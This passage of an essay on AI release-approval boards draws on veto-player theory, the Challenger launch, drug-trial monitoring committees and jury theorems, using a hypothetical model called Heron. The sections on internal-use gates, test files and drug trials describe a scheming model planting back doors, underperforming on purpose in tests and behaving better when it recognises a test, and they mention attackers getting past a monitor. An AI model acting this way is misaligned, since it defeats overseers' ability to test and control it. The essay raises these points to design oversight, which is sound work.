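| 4 | 0 to 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 to 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 to 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 6 to 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 to 10 | 8 | 9 |

In this example, a bare veto has no effect until the board's favourite is past 6, halfway between what the chief executive wants and the fallback. A company could therefore appoint a board far more cautious than its chief executive and still get the chief executive's preferred release every time. Past 6, each further step of caution by the board moves the outcome two steps.

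### Conditions and the fear of refusing

The power to set conditions helps some boards more than others. A board at 9 gains only one step from it, because its veto already forces the chief executive to offer 8. A board at 6 gains four steps, the most of any board in the example. Boards like the one at 6 are probably more common, because companies seem more likely to appoint people who want releases with good safeguards than people who want hardly any releases. For these boards, the power to set conditions could be worth more than the veto.

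OpenAI's safety committee can set the terms for a model's release. Anthropic's directors and trustees, when their consent is needed, could presumably refuse and explain what would change their minds, but the company's policy doesn't entitle them to set the terms.

A board gets the full benefit of setting conditions only if its version is final. If the chief executive can respond to the board's conditions with a revised package and a deadline, the chief executive becomes the agenda setter again. Tsebelis describes a similar change in the European Union. Under a procedure introduced in 1987, the European Parliament made the last proposal on certain laws, and the Council of Ministers, which represents national governments, responded. Under a procedure agreed in 1991, the Council made a final take-it-or-leave-it offer to Parliament. Tsebelis argues that the advantage of proposing therefore passed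 from Parliament to the Council, though he admits his account is simplified, and other scholars have disputed it.

The idea that a veto alone may be worth little is old. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) traces it to the Roman historian Livy, who described how the tribunes of the plebs became objects of contempt. The tribunes could protest with their veto, but their opponents held executive power.

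A bare veto is even weaker if the board is afraid to use it. Members might think that holding Heron back would leave hospitals without a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, or would drive customers to a more careless company. A board that wants 6 but thinks blocking the release would be a disaster may accept an unrestricted release at 0. A chief executive who knows this has no reason to offer anything better than 2.

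A less drastic fallback can therefore make a board stronger. Suppose a refusal sends Heron to a supervised trial, at 8, instead of back to the laboratory. A board that prefers 6 is then two steps from the fallback, so it accepts nothing below 4, and the chief executive has to switch off the dangerous functions. If a refusal meant that Heron went only to vetted firms, at 6, the board would get what it wanted. But a fallback below 6 would be too mild for the board. At 4, for example, the chief executive would prefer the fallback to anything stricter, so the outcome would be 4.

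Romer and Rosenthal reached a similar conclusion about public spending. Congress was considering a law that would require every federal programme to be justified from zero at least once every five years. The law was meant to cut waste, but they warned that it could increase waste in programmes most legislators couldn't bear to lose, because agencies could threaten legislators with a budget of zero. For important programmes, they thought a fallback budget above zero would control spending better.

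### Where the example is too simple

The example depends on the chief executive knowing exactly what the board will accept. Suppose the chief executive thinks the board is equally likely to be at 6 or at 8. Proposing 2, the chief executive's favourite, has an even chance of being accepted. If it is refused, there is no release, which is eight steps away, so the average distance is four steps. Proposing 6 gives a certain result four steps away. The two choices are therefore equally good, but 6 becomes the better offer if the chief executive thinks the board is even slightly more likely to be at 8. A moderate board can therefore gain when the chief executive is unsure of its position. This uncertainty can also lead to refusals that nobody wanted. Tsebelis gives the example of Charles de Gaulle, who misjudged French voters and lost a referendum in 1969.

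The example also keeps everyone's favourite fixed. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, objects that people choose policies for the results they believe those policies will produce, not for their own sake. A board member who wants to avoid a wave of cyberattacks may favour 4 on Monday and 9 on Thursday, after reading that a hired team got past Heron's monitor in an afternoon. The new evidence changes the member's favourite without changing the goal. If management controls the evidence, it can move the board's favourite towards its own without offering any concession, and the example would not show this.

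A third simplification is that a step in either direction counts the same. Tsebelis acknowledges that in a realistic model, people would care whether an outcome is above or below their favourite. He thinks this would complicate the presentation without changing the logic, but it would change the numbers here. If a board at 6 considers a step towards looser release twice as bad as a step towards stricter release, it will accept nothing below 4. A safety-minded board may well feel this way, which would make its veto stronger than the table shows.

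Real releases also involve several decisions, including who gets the model, when, with which functions and under what monitoring. This makes some agreements easier. If the chief executive cares mostly about beating a rival to market and the board cares mostly about who can use Heron, they can agree to launch on Tuesday and sell only to vetted firms. Both may prefer that to any compromise on a single scale.

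Absorption is also harder when there are several questions to decide. With two veto players, a third is sure to add nothing only if its preferred outcome lies on the straight line between theirs. With three, a fourth's preferred outcome has to lie inside the triangle formed by theirs. If the chief executive and the existing board disagree only about cyberattacks, a body that worries about biological weapons will probably lie off the line between them, and could block releases that both of them accept. Someone who wants a new body to make a difference could look for a risk that the existing veto players tend to neglect, and not only for more cautious people.

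When a board votes by majority on several questions, it may no longer have one deciding member. One majority can prefer plan A to plan B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Tsebelis shows that the proposals a majority will accept stay within a limited distance of a central area among the members' favourites, so it is usually reasonable to treat the body as roughly one person. This approximation works best for large parliaments and will probably be rougher for a board of five.

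The theory also leaves out rewards and punishments. Ganghof criticises this omission and offers a useful measure, the sacrifice ratio, which is the furthest a veto player will go from its favourite outcome to reach an agreement, divided by the distance from its favourite to the fallback. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of 1, meaning that veto players will accept any improvement on the fallback, however small. Ganghof points out that an opposition party may lose votes by helping a government succeed, so it will turn down small improvements, and its ratio will be below 1.

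The same could be true of a board member who fears being blamed for approving a model that later does harm. With a ratio of 0.6, a board at 6 will accept a proposal no more than 2.4 steps from its favourite, so the chief executive has to offer 3.6 instead of 2. But the ratio can also be above 1. If directors expect angry employees, hostile investors and the loss of their seats when they refuse, a board at 8 might have a ratio of 2. It would then accept 4, where before it would accept nothing below 6. OpenAI's directors faced that kind of pressure after they dismissed Altman.

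Deals across several decisions raise a similar problem. A chief executive might win the board's consent today by promising it a larger testing budget or a stricter policy on the next model. Tsebelis doesn't deny that such deals happen, but he excludes them because, he argues, allowing them would make almost any outcome acceptable and systematic analysis impossible. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a theory of legislatures, but someone judging a particular board should still ask what else the board wants from the chief executive.

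Finally, the chief executive in the example makes one offer, and the board answers once. Romer and Rosenthal's original model has the same limit, and their *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) considers uncertain turnout and a series of votes. In a company, the chief executive can bring back a refused proposal the next week with a better monitor. A board that expects this has more reason to refuse the first offer. If the board will review ten more models, it may also refuse one to show that it is serious.

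A body without a veto can also gain power from being able to delay a decision. Tsebelis concedes that his framework ignores impatience. In earlier work with Jeannette Money, he found that the House of Lords had stopped bills by delaying them until an election, when the government abandoned them. Under his own counting rule, the Lords should have had no effect. When a rival is launching the same week, a committee that can only delay Heron for a month may get real concessions. The map should therefore include bodies that can only delay a release, and state how long they can delay it, even though they don't count as veto players.

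### How well the theory has held up

Researchers have mostly tested whether governments change policy less when they contain veto players who disagree strongly. Tsebelis looked at laws on working time and working conditions in European parliamentary democracies and found that significant laws were rarer where the governing parties were further apart. Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall but fewer important ones.

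Ganghof found this result weaker than it looks. The most divided government produced, on average, about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. The result also depended heavily on four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant without them. Three of the four had been in office for a very long time, which gave them longer to pass laws.

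A larger study gives the theory better support. For *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) collected about 5,600 reform measures in 13 countries, beginning in the mid-1980s. They found that coalitions with no more parties than they needed for a majority introduced significantly fewer reforms when their two most extreme parties were further apart. This fits the idea that the distance between veto players matters, not just their number. This finding is weaker evidence for the Heron example, which depends on who makes the proposal and how bad the fallback is.

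Romer and Rosenthal proposed a direct test of the effect of the fallback. In Oregon, a school district could spend a certain amount without asking the voters, and this fallback depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Some districts had a generous fallback and others had almost nothing, for reasons unrelated to their present needs. If the model is right, the districts with the lowest fallback should have the highest approved budgets, other things being equal. The 1978 article sets out this prediction but doesn't report results.

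Ganghof's broader complaint is that veto explanations are too easy to construct. A researcher who wants to show that a veto mattered can adjust who counts as a player, or what the players wanted, until the explanation fits the outcome. Nobody can observe preferences directly, and researchers often infer them from the decisions they are trying to explain. Tsebelis limits the freedom to choose who counts as a player by setting counting rules in advance, including the rule on absorption. He accepts that predicting a specific outcome requires knowing the players' preferences, the fallback and the agenda setter. When these are unclear, he makes only the weaker prediction that large changes will be rare, and relies on getting similar results across many countries and kinds of policy. Ganghof doubts that the labour-law test could have disproved the theory, because its measure of what the parties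 wanted was so crude. He suggests treating the theory as a coherent framework that needs further assumptions before anyone can test it.

Ganghof also warns against assuming absorption too quickly. Tsebelis expects constitutional judges to add little as veto players, because the parties that appoint them choose people who share their views. In Germany, judges and politicians share the principle that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But politicians have to balance that principle against budgets, elections and economic efficiency, while judges have to reach a decision they can defend in law. The constitutional court therefore became a crucial veto player on taxation. A release board could likewise disagree with the chief executive who chose its members, if its duties are different enough. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, and this rule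 could lead them to disagree with the chief executive even if they start with similar opinions.

### Trying it on a real board

These criticisms are a reason for someone judging a board not to trust the theory's precise predictions, but the theory is still useful for organising an interview. The interviewer can write down five or six versions of a recent release, from the loosest to the strictest. They can then ask each member separately which version they would have chosen, and which is the loosest they would have accepted if the only alternative had been the fallback. Applying the board's voting rule to the second set of answers gives the loosest release that could have passed.

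If that release is at least as loose as what the chief executive wanted, a veto alone would not have changed the outcome, however cautious the members sound. If it is stricter, a veto could have changed the outcome, perhaps without the board using it, because a chief executive who expects a refusal may tighten the proposal first. The members' first choices show how much more the board might have obtained by setting the conditions itself.

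The interviewer should ask the members again after they have read the full test results. A large change in their answers would mean that control of the evidence matters more than the voting rule. The interviewer should not show the chief executive the members' individual answers, because a chief executive who knows the least the board will accept can offer only that.

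## Setting which decisions need consent, what happens without it, and what evidence is required

Such an interview is useful only if the members know which release they are judging, what happens if they refuse, and what the tests found. A company should settle these matters in the board's founding rules, before anyone has a launch date to protect.

### Where to put the gates

A gate is a point at which work on a model stops until the board consents. There are five natural places for one.

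| Gate | What the board can examine | What stays in place if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Forecasts of the model's abilities, the security plan, the dates for tests during training | The company's existing models |
| Internal use | The first full test results, and the list of staff and tasks | The model stays in a sealed test environment |
| Limited access | Tests of the safeguards, and the list of customers | Staff go on using the model |
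| General release | What happened under limited access | The selected customers keep their access |
| Later upgrade | Differences from the last version the board approved | The old version stays on sale |

Members can't test a model before its training run, but they can ask staff what abilities they expect based on smaller models, how they will protect the weights from theft, and when they will pause the run for tests. Companies train many small models, so they should need the board's consent only for runs above a certain size. Without this requirement, a board would struggle to enforce a rule like OpenAI's on safeguards during development.

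A company is most likely to leave out the gate before internal use. Suppose Heron finishes training in March. In April the company's engineers start using it to write code for its successor, and in June the board meets for the first time to consider general release. Stix and colleagues worry that in the meantime a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, could corrupt data or plant back doors in later models while appearing safe. If Heron were such a model, a refusal in June would protect customers but leave Heron's code in the successor. By June the sales staff have probably also promised customers a date, so a member who wants to refuse must justify a much larger loss than in April.

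Stix and colleagues propose an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would decide whether staff may use a model. A separate team of technical and governance staff would first test the model, restrict its use, and report to the board on the tests and restrictions. The board's members would be independent experts or, for systems that threaten national security, government officials. They would read the report and consult outside specialists if unsure. If they approved internal use, they would write a policy on who may use the model and for what. For example, security researchers might get full access and the sales team little or none. Afterwards, the board could review usage daily, audit permissions after a near miss, and ask for regular updates on the model's abilities.

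Daily reviews would need full-time staff. A board of part-time directors could approve the usage policy and leave others to write and run it, so the directors also wouldn't be judging their own work. The best parts of the proposal are that the tests come before staff use and that the people who run the tests don't make the decision.

### Telling minor updates from major ones

A company can change a model that is already on sale every few weeks. Suppose Heron's developer makes 40 changes a year and the board has time to examine eight of them properly. Somebody has to sort the changes, using rules that the board has approved. A change should go to the board if it does any of these things:

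- raises the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities by more than a set margin;
- gives the model new tools or permissions, or lets it work for much longer without supervision;
- removes or weakens a safeguard;
- opens the model to a new kind of customer;
- makes the weights public.

Staff should measure the margin from the last version the board approved, not from the version just before. Heron completed 62 of 80 hacking tasks when the board approved it. Suppose the margin is five tasks, and four updates in a row each add four, taking the score to 66, 70, 74 and 78. None of these updates would reach the board if staff compared each with its predecessor, but the second would if they compared it with 62. At 78, the test also has little room left to measure further improvement, so the rules should require testers to introduce a harder one well before that.

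Whoever classes changes as major or minor can keep almost anything away from the board, so this person's bonus should not depend on the launch date. The board can check the classifications by asking for a monthly list of every change classed as minor and picking two at random for full testing. If the tests show that a change was major, the company can withdraw it, provided the model runs on the company's own computers.

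To keep up with frequent releases, a board can approve a range of changes in advance. It might allow any update to Heron until the end of March, as long as the hacking score stays at 67 or below, the monitor stays on, and the customers stay the same. The permission should expire because attackers get better over time, even if the model hasn't changed.

Changes that only tighten the safeguards should not need consent in advance. If criminals have found a use for one of Heron's functions, the staff should be able to switch it off immediately. But replacing a monitor doesn't automatically count as tightening, because a new monitor that catches new attacks can miss old ones. The staff should test the new monitor against the old attacks before they make the change, or straight afterwards in an emergency.

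### What happens if the board says nothing

A consent rule blocks a release until the board agrees, while an objection rule lets it go ahead on its planned date unless the board objects in time. The two rules usually give the same result if every member attends and votes, but they give different results when members are absent or undecided.

Suppose a board of five needs three votes to act, and two members are travelling. Under a consent rule, the other three must all vote for Heron's release, so one doubter can stop it. Under an objection rule, they must all vote against the release to block it, so one supporter can let it through.

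The rules also give management opposite incentives. Under an objection rule, a chief executive who wants to launch benefits if the board gets a long file two days before the deadline, or if a vacant seat goes unfilled. Either is more likely to delay the launch under a consent rule, so the chief executive has a reason to send the file earlier and help get the seat filled.

The usual complaint about a consent rule is that members can block a release by doing nothing, which is the "filibuster" that OpenAI wanted to prevent. A deadline deals with this as long as the model isn't released when the board misses it. Automatic release would turn the consent rule back into an objection rule. The board could have ten working days from receiving a complete file, with its own secretary, not the launch team, judging whether the file is complete. If the board doesn't decide in time, the model should stay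 at the last stage the board approved, and each member should have to explain the delay in writing. Keeping the model at that stage also gives a moderate board the milder fallback that helps it in bargaining.

A quorum should depend on members' expertise as well as their number. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) suggests that committees monitoring drug trials define a quorum at their first meeting, including which scientific disciplines must be represented. By the same reasoning, three members who know nothing about computer security should not be able to approve Heron. The guidance also suggests some overlap in expertise on committees that meet often, since not every member will attend every meeting. It describes meeting in person as preferable, but meeting by telephone as acceptable when something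 is urgent.

An objection rule is reasonable for changes that the company can reverse within hours, including most updates classed as minor in the screening. It is a poor rule for a general release, and a worse one for publishing weights, because members may stay silent for reasons unrelated to the model.

### How the burden of proof moved before the Challenger launch

A consent rule can fail even when everybody follows the procedure. NASA's rule for the space shuttle in January 1986 required each contractor to certify in writing that its part was ready to fly. Managers at three higher levels then reviewed the certificates.

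Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, whose joints were sealed with rubber O-rings. On the afternoon of January 27, its engineers learned that Challenger would launch the next morning in a forecast temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C). When the engineer Roger Boisjoly inspected the boosters after that flight, he found black grease between the seals, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one.

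The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the teleconference that followed. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F or warmer. George Hardy, a senior engineer at the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that after 24 successful flights Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, and that the criterion might ground the shuttle until April.

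Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again. A senior executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart shortly after takeoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

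Since Hardy would not go against Thiokol, the company in effect had a veto that evening. Its managers gave it up after the burden of proof was reversed. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could have proved that, and Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, still describes the demand as impossible in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that if an engineer had proved that all the seals would fail, the engineer would have been wrong, because five of them held.

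Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The executive who told Lund to change hats said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Even if both men were right, the engineers were still trying to prove a failure before it happened.

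Reinartz's question served as a small objection rule, and it worked badly. Boisjoly still opposed the launch but didn't say so, because he had already made his case twice and thought the decision now belonged to management. The top officials consented without knowing about the dispute, because Reinartz chose not to tell them. They also didn't know that Mulloy had restricted launches in 1985 because of the seals and then waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

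A release board can guard against this by wording its motions carefully. Members should vote on whether management has shown that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than on whether anyone has shown that Heron is dangerous.

Mulloy's complaint still deserves an answer. Nobody can prove that a model is safe, either, and a board that makes a new demand just before every release will lose support even among people who want it to be strict. The board and management should therefore agree beforehand on what evidence will be enough, and treat any use outside the tested conditions as unproven. No shuttle had flown with its seals below 53°F, so such a rule would have given a reason to wait without requiring Boisjoly to quantify the risk.

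### Who writes the file and what goes into it

The file is the set of documents the board reads before it votes. The people who tested the model should write it, and the launch team should be able to reply in a separate note but not edit the file. A thick file can still leave out the main problem. Challenger's readiness reviews filled several inches of paper but did not mention the trouble with the seals.

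The authors' place in the company affects what they write. In 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote that safety work should play an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics argue that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product. Both points seem partly right. A team that works beside the researchers should hear about problems sooner, but its boss is also responsible for research progress. A board could keep most of the benefit by having the authors sign the file and send it directly to the board before anyone above them changes it.

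The board also needs access to the raw results, because a summary leaves out a lot. If members read in the file that attackers got past Heron's monitor in 3% of attempts, they still don't know whether the successful attempts produced harmless trivia or complete plans for an attack. At least one member, or an adviser who works for the board, should read a sample of the test records and talk to the testers without their managers in the room.

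Stix and colleagues also recommend bringing in outside specialists. These specialists should have enough time and be able to read the reasoning the model writes before it answers, train the model further, and use the software that connects it to tools. Testers who can't train the model further may mistake its refusals for a lack of ability. The specialists would sign confidentiality agreements and might have to work on the company's premises.

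Access to the model's reasoning may also help reveal deliberate underperformance, which could make the whole file unreliable. A scheming model might do badly on purpose in a test of, say, biological weapons knowledge so that its developers consider it harmless. Whoever writes the file should therefore explain how they looked for this and how confident they are that they would have found it.

The authors should also state what nobody tested. For Heron, the list might include attacks in languages other than English, several copies of the model working together, and any task that takes longer than eight hours. They should explain each gap and say whether the proposed release would let customers use the model that way.

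### How monitoring committees work in drug trials

Since at least the early 1960s, medical researchers have had committees that see the evidence before the people who hope for a good result do. In a large drug trial, researchers usually assign patients at random to get either the new drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or the standard treatment. Often neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting what. The company responsible for the trial, called the sponsor, shouldn't know how the two groups compare, because it might be tempted to change the trial to suit the results. But someone has to compare them in case the drug is killing people.

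A data monitoring committee reviews a clinical trial's results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping it. It can have as few as three members, typically doctors from the relevant field and at least one statistician. Before the first patient enrols, the FDA would like the committee to meet, discuss the trial's design, and agree with the sponsor on how it will monitor the results and when it might recommend stopping.

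While the trial runs, a statistician with no other role in it prepares reports comparing the two groups. Each meeting usually begins with an open session, where the sponsor can discuss topics such as recruitment and missing data. The sponsor then leaves, and the members and the statistician examine the comparison in private. The FDA recommends that members know which group received the drug, since otherwise they can't weigh its harms against its benefits. During the trial, the committee is generally the only group with access to unblinded results on both safety and effectiveness, as the law firm King & Spalding (2024) notes in its discussion of the FDA's draft revised guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

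The plan usually sets stopping boundaries, which specify how large a difference would justify ending the trial early. Suppose a trial has two equal groups and will end after 200 deaths, with a review after every 40. If the drug does nothing, each death is equally likely to occur in either group. After the first 40, a split of 27 to 13 would be statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. But if the committee applied that standard at all five reviews, it would have about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at least once, even if the drug had no effect.

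One common solution, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires much stronger evidence at early reviews than at later ones. In this trial, it requires a gap of 30 deaths between the two groups at every review, which means a split of 35 to 5 after 40 deaths but only 115 to 85 after 200. The chance that a useless drug crosses the boundary at any of the five reviews is then no more than about 5%.

Members don't have to recommend stopping when the results cross a boundary. They may not, for example, if the drug clearly works but has begun to cause a worrying side effect. The FDA also considers it usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit. In this trial, the committee might consider stopping if the drug group had 20 more deaths than the other group, rather than 30.

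After each review, the committee monitoring a drug trial makes a recommendation, most often to carry on as planned. It can also suggest a lower dose, extra screening of patients or a pause in enrolment. The sponsor makes the decision, but it seems to ignore the advice only rarely and would find doing so awkward. The sponsor may have to report the safety finding behind the advice to the FDA, which wants to be told of every safety-related recommendation, and it will need the FDA's approval to sell the drug. A release board that can only advise should not expect the same respect unless management has similar reasons to listen.

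According to the FDA, these committees are rarely, if ever, completely independent, because the sponsor usually chooses and pays the members. But they can receive evidence that hasn't passed through the sponsor's managers. A release board could copy that arrangement even if it can't find members with no ties to the company.

### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

An AI company's engineers need the test results to repair the safeguards, so a release board can't be the only group that sees the results. The board can insist that the testers send them to it and the chief executive at the same time.

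Drug trials also count the outcome that people care about, such as deaths, while 62 completed hacking tasks are only a sign of what criminals might do with Heron. A release board has no comparison group, and the disasters it worries about are too rare to wait for and count. A limit of 67 tasks is a judgement about a substitute for the real danger, even if it looks as exact as a gap of 30 deaths. The company may also need a new test for its next model. A scheming model might recognise a test and behave better until it ends, which a drug can't do.

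Repeated looks at the data cause a different problem in AI testing, where engineers can patch a safeguard and retest it until it passes. Suppose Heron's monitor has a serious weakness that the patches don't fix, and each round of attacks has a 20% chance of missing it. Over five rounds, the chance that at least one misses it is about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the file contains only a round that missed the weakness, the board will probably approve a bad monitor. Members need the results of every round, and the company should decide in advance which one will count.

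The FDA's view that harm needs less proof than benefit suits a release board. One convincing attack on Heron's monitor can justify delaying a launch, but the board needs far more evidence than one failed attack to approve it.

### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Company directors usually depend on the chief executive for information, and a chief executive who expects them to interfere may withhold it. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, the board advises the chief executive and can also take over a decision. Sharing information with the board improves its advice but also makes it more likely to take over.

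In the model, the chief executive shares information if the better advice is worth at least as much as the expected loss of control. The expected loss is the extra chance that an informed board will take over, multiplied by how much the chief executive would lose if it did. That extra chance rises in proportion to the board's independence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that better advice is worth 3 points to the chief executive, who would lose 20 points by losing control. With a fully independent board, sharing information raises the chance of losing control by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of 6 points, so the chief executive shares nothing. With a board half as independent, the chance rises by 15 percentage points and the expected loss is 3 points, which equals the value of the advice, so the chief executive is just willing to share. In the model, the chief executive shares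 everything up to a certain level of board independence and nothing beyond it.

Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may do better with a friendlier board. That probably doesn't apply to a release board, which gives the chief executive much less useful advice. If the advice in the example were worth nothing, the chief executive would withhold information from any board with even a little independence. Making the board friendlier would then weaken it and bring in hardly any more information.

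They also consider separating the two jobs, as some European countries do, with one board that manages and advises and another that supervises. In the model, the chief executive can then talk freely to the advisers, who are assumed to pass nothing on to the supervisors. The supervisors can be as strict as the shareholders like. But if the chief executive values control highly, the supervisors learn only what they can find out for themselves. A company that keeps its release board out of product strategy would have the same problem.

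Adams and Ferreira explain why punishing a chief executive for withholding information may fail. Part-time directors may not know what to ask for, and punishing silence makes little sense if there is a good chance that the chief executive had nothing to report. A list of required tests makes silence easier to interpret. If the rules require a biology test and the file contains no result, members can see the gap, and somebody has to sign a statement that the test did not take place.

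The model is a theoretical argument rather than a study of real boards, and Adams and Ferreira acknowledge that its implications about how much managers share would be difficult to test. Real chief executives can also be open about one subject and silent about another. The most useful point for a release board is that making directors more independent won't do enough unless they also get better access to information.

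The most helpful rights are those that don't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. Testers should send their results to the board directly. Members should be able to question any employee, and to hire their own technical adviser and outside testers with a budget that management can't cut during a review. Employees who disagree with the file should be able to attach a note to it. At NASA, such a note would have put Boisjoly's doubts in front of the officials whom Reinartz didn't tell. Management should also have to report new findings until the model's release, not just until the vote. Broad access makes leaks more likely, so the company could reasonably ask members to read the most dangerous details on its premises.

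### A checklist for submitting a model

The board's secretary can use this list to decide whether a file is complete and the deadline can start to run.

1. The decision management wants: the gate, the exact version of the model, the customers, the planned date, and what stays in place if the board does not consent.
2. Everything that has changed since the last version the board approved, including the updates that staff classed as minor.
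3. The result of every required test of dangerous capabilities, next to the warning level and the date on which the company set that level.
4. Every round of attacks on the safeguards, including the rounds that the safeguards failed, and the rule for which round counts.
5. The location of the raw results, and the names of the people who ran the tests.
6. The outside testers' own report, unedited, with a note of how much time and what access they had.
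7. How the testers looked for deliberate underperformance.
8. What nobody tested, the reason for each gap, and whether the release would expose anyone to it.
9. The most plausible ways in which somebody could still do severe harm with the model, and management's case that the remaining risk is acceptable.
10. Every exception to the company's own safety rules since the last submission, with the name of the person who allowed it.
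11. Objections from staff in their own words, including any that management considers resolved.
12. The signs that would lead the company to restrict or withdraw the model, who can order this at night or at a weekend, and how long it would take.
13. The signatures of the file's authors, and a statement signed by the chief executive that he or she knows of nothing important that the file leaves out.

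## Choosing the number of members and the votes needed to block

Once the board has a complete file, its decision depends on how many members read it and how many must object to block the model's release. The veto-player example treated the board as one person with fixed preferences. Here, all the members want to stop unsafe models and let safe ones through, but each can be wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

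In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group judges better than one person. His jury theorem covers majority votes on a question with one right answer and one wrong answer. It assumes that members err independently and that each has the same chance of being right, which is above 50%. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd-numbered groups, to avoid ties), and a very large group is almost certain to be right.

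Suppose each member of a board independently judges 70% of models correctly. With three members, all three are right 34% of the time and exactly two are right 44% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. This rises to 84% with five members, 87% with seven and 90% with nine. Two more members add eight percentage points to a board of one but fewer than three to a board of seven.

These figures hold only if the new members are as good as the old ones, which is hard to arrange when so few people can judge a test of bioweapons capability. Suppose a company starts with the three best people it can find, each right 80% of the time, so their majority is right 90% of the time. Adding two people who are right only 60% of the time lowers that figure to 87%, while adding two who are right 70% of the time raises it to 91%. A company that can't find a fourth and fifth member nearly as good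 as the first three may do better to stop at three, at least under majority voting.

### When members make the same mistakes

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to defend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), secret voting doesn't guarantee it, because people who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence or learned the same methods. Members of a release board usually share both. If the testers missed a flaw in Heron, all five members will read a file that doesn't mention it.

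A common formula estimates roughly how much correlated errors weaken a board. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the group is about as accurate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, five members are equivalent to about 1.7 independent people and nine to 1.8, and no board, however large, reaches 2. The formula is exact for the average of several numerical estimates but only approximate for votes.

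Suppose, as a made-up example, that five files in six are sound and the sixth is misleading. Each member is right about 80% of the sound files and 20% of the misleading ones, which is 70% overall. If members' errors were independent, the majority would be right 84% of the time with five members and 90% with nine. In this example, it is right 79% of the time with five and 82% with nine. Even a board of a thousand would be right only about 83% of the time, because it would be wrong about nearly every misleading file.

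Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the Condorcet jury theorem that allows for misleading evidence (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In their version, larger groups are still more likely to be right as long as the evidence is helpful more often than misleading, but their accuracy is limited by how often the evidence misleads. A company with a five-member board and some money to spare should therefore probably spend it on a second team of testers rather than two more members.

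### How many objections should block a release

Releasing an unsafe model and holding back a safe one can do very different amounts of harm, but a majority vote gives the two mistakes equal weight. The company can account for the difference when it chooses the blocking minority, the smallest number of members whose votes stop a release.

Suppose a board has five members who err independently. Each objects to an unsafe model 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. If one objection is enough to block a release, an unsafe model gets through only when all five members miss the problem, which happens about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But the board would also block 41% of safe models, because all five members accept a safe model only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

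The last two columns of the table assume that the company submits 1,000 models and that 100 of them are unsafe. No company will submit that many, but the assumption makes the rates easier to compare.

| Objections that block | Approvals needed to release | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped | Unsafe models released, of 100 | Safe models stopped, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99% | 41% | 1 | 369 |
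| 2 | 4 | 91% | 8% | 9 | 73 |
| 3 | 3 | 68% | 1% | 32 | 8 |

Simple majority voting (bottom row) misses almost a third of unsafe models, even though each member does better than chance. Requiring two objections instead of three catches 23 more unsafe models but stops about 66 more safe ones, which is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model is at least three times as bad as stopping a safe one. Requiring one objection instead of two catches only about eight more unsafe models and stops 295 more safe ones, which is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model is at least 38 times as bad.

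These limits depend on the share of submitted models that are unsafe. If one in a hundred is unsafe instead of one in ten, the limits rise to about 31 and 420. A company can therefore reasonably require more objections to block a release if it screens its models before submitting them to the board and somebody has checked that the screening works.

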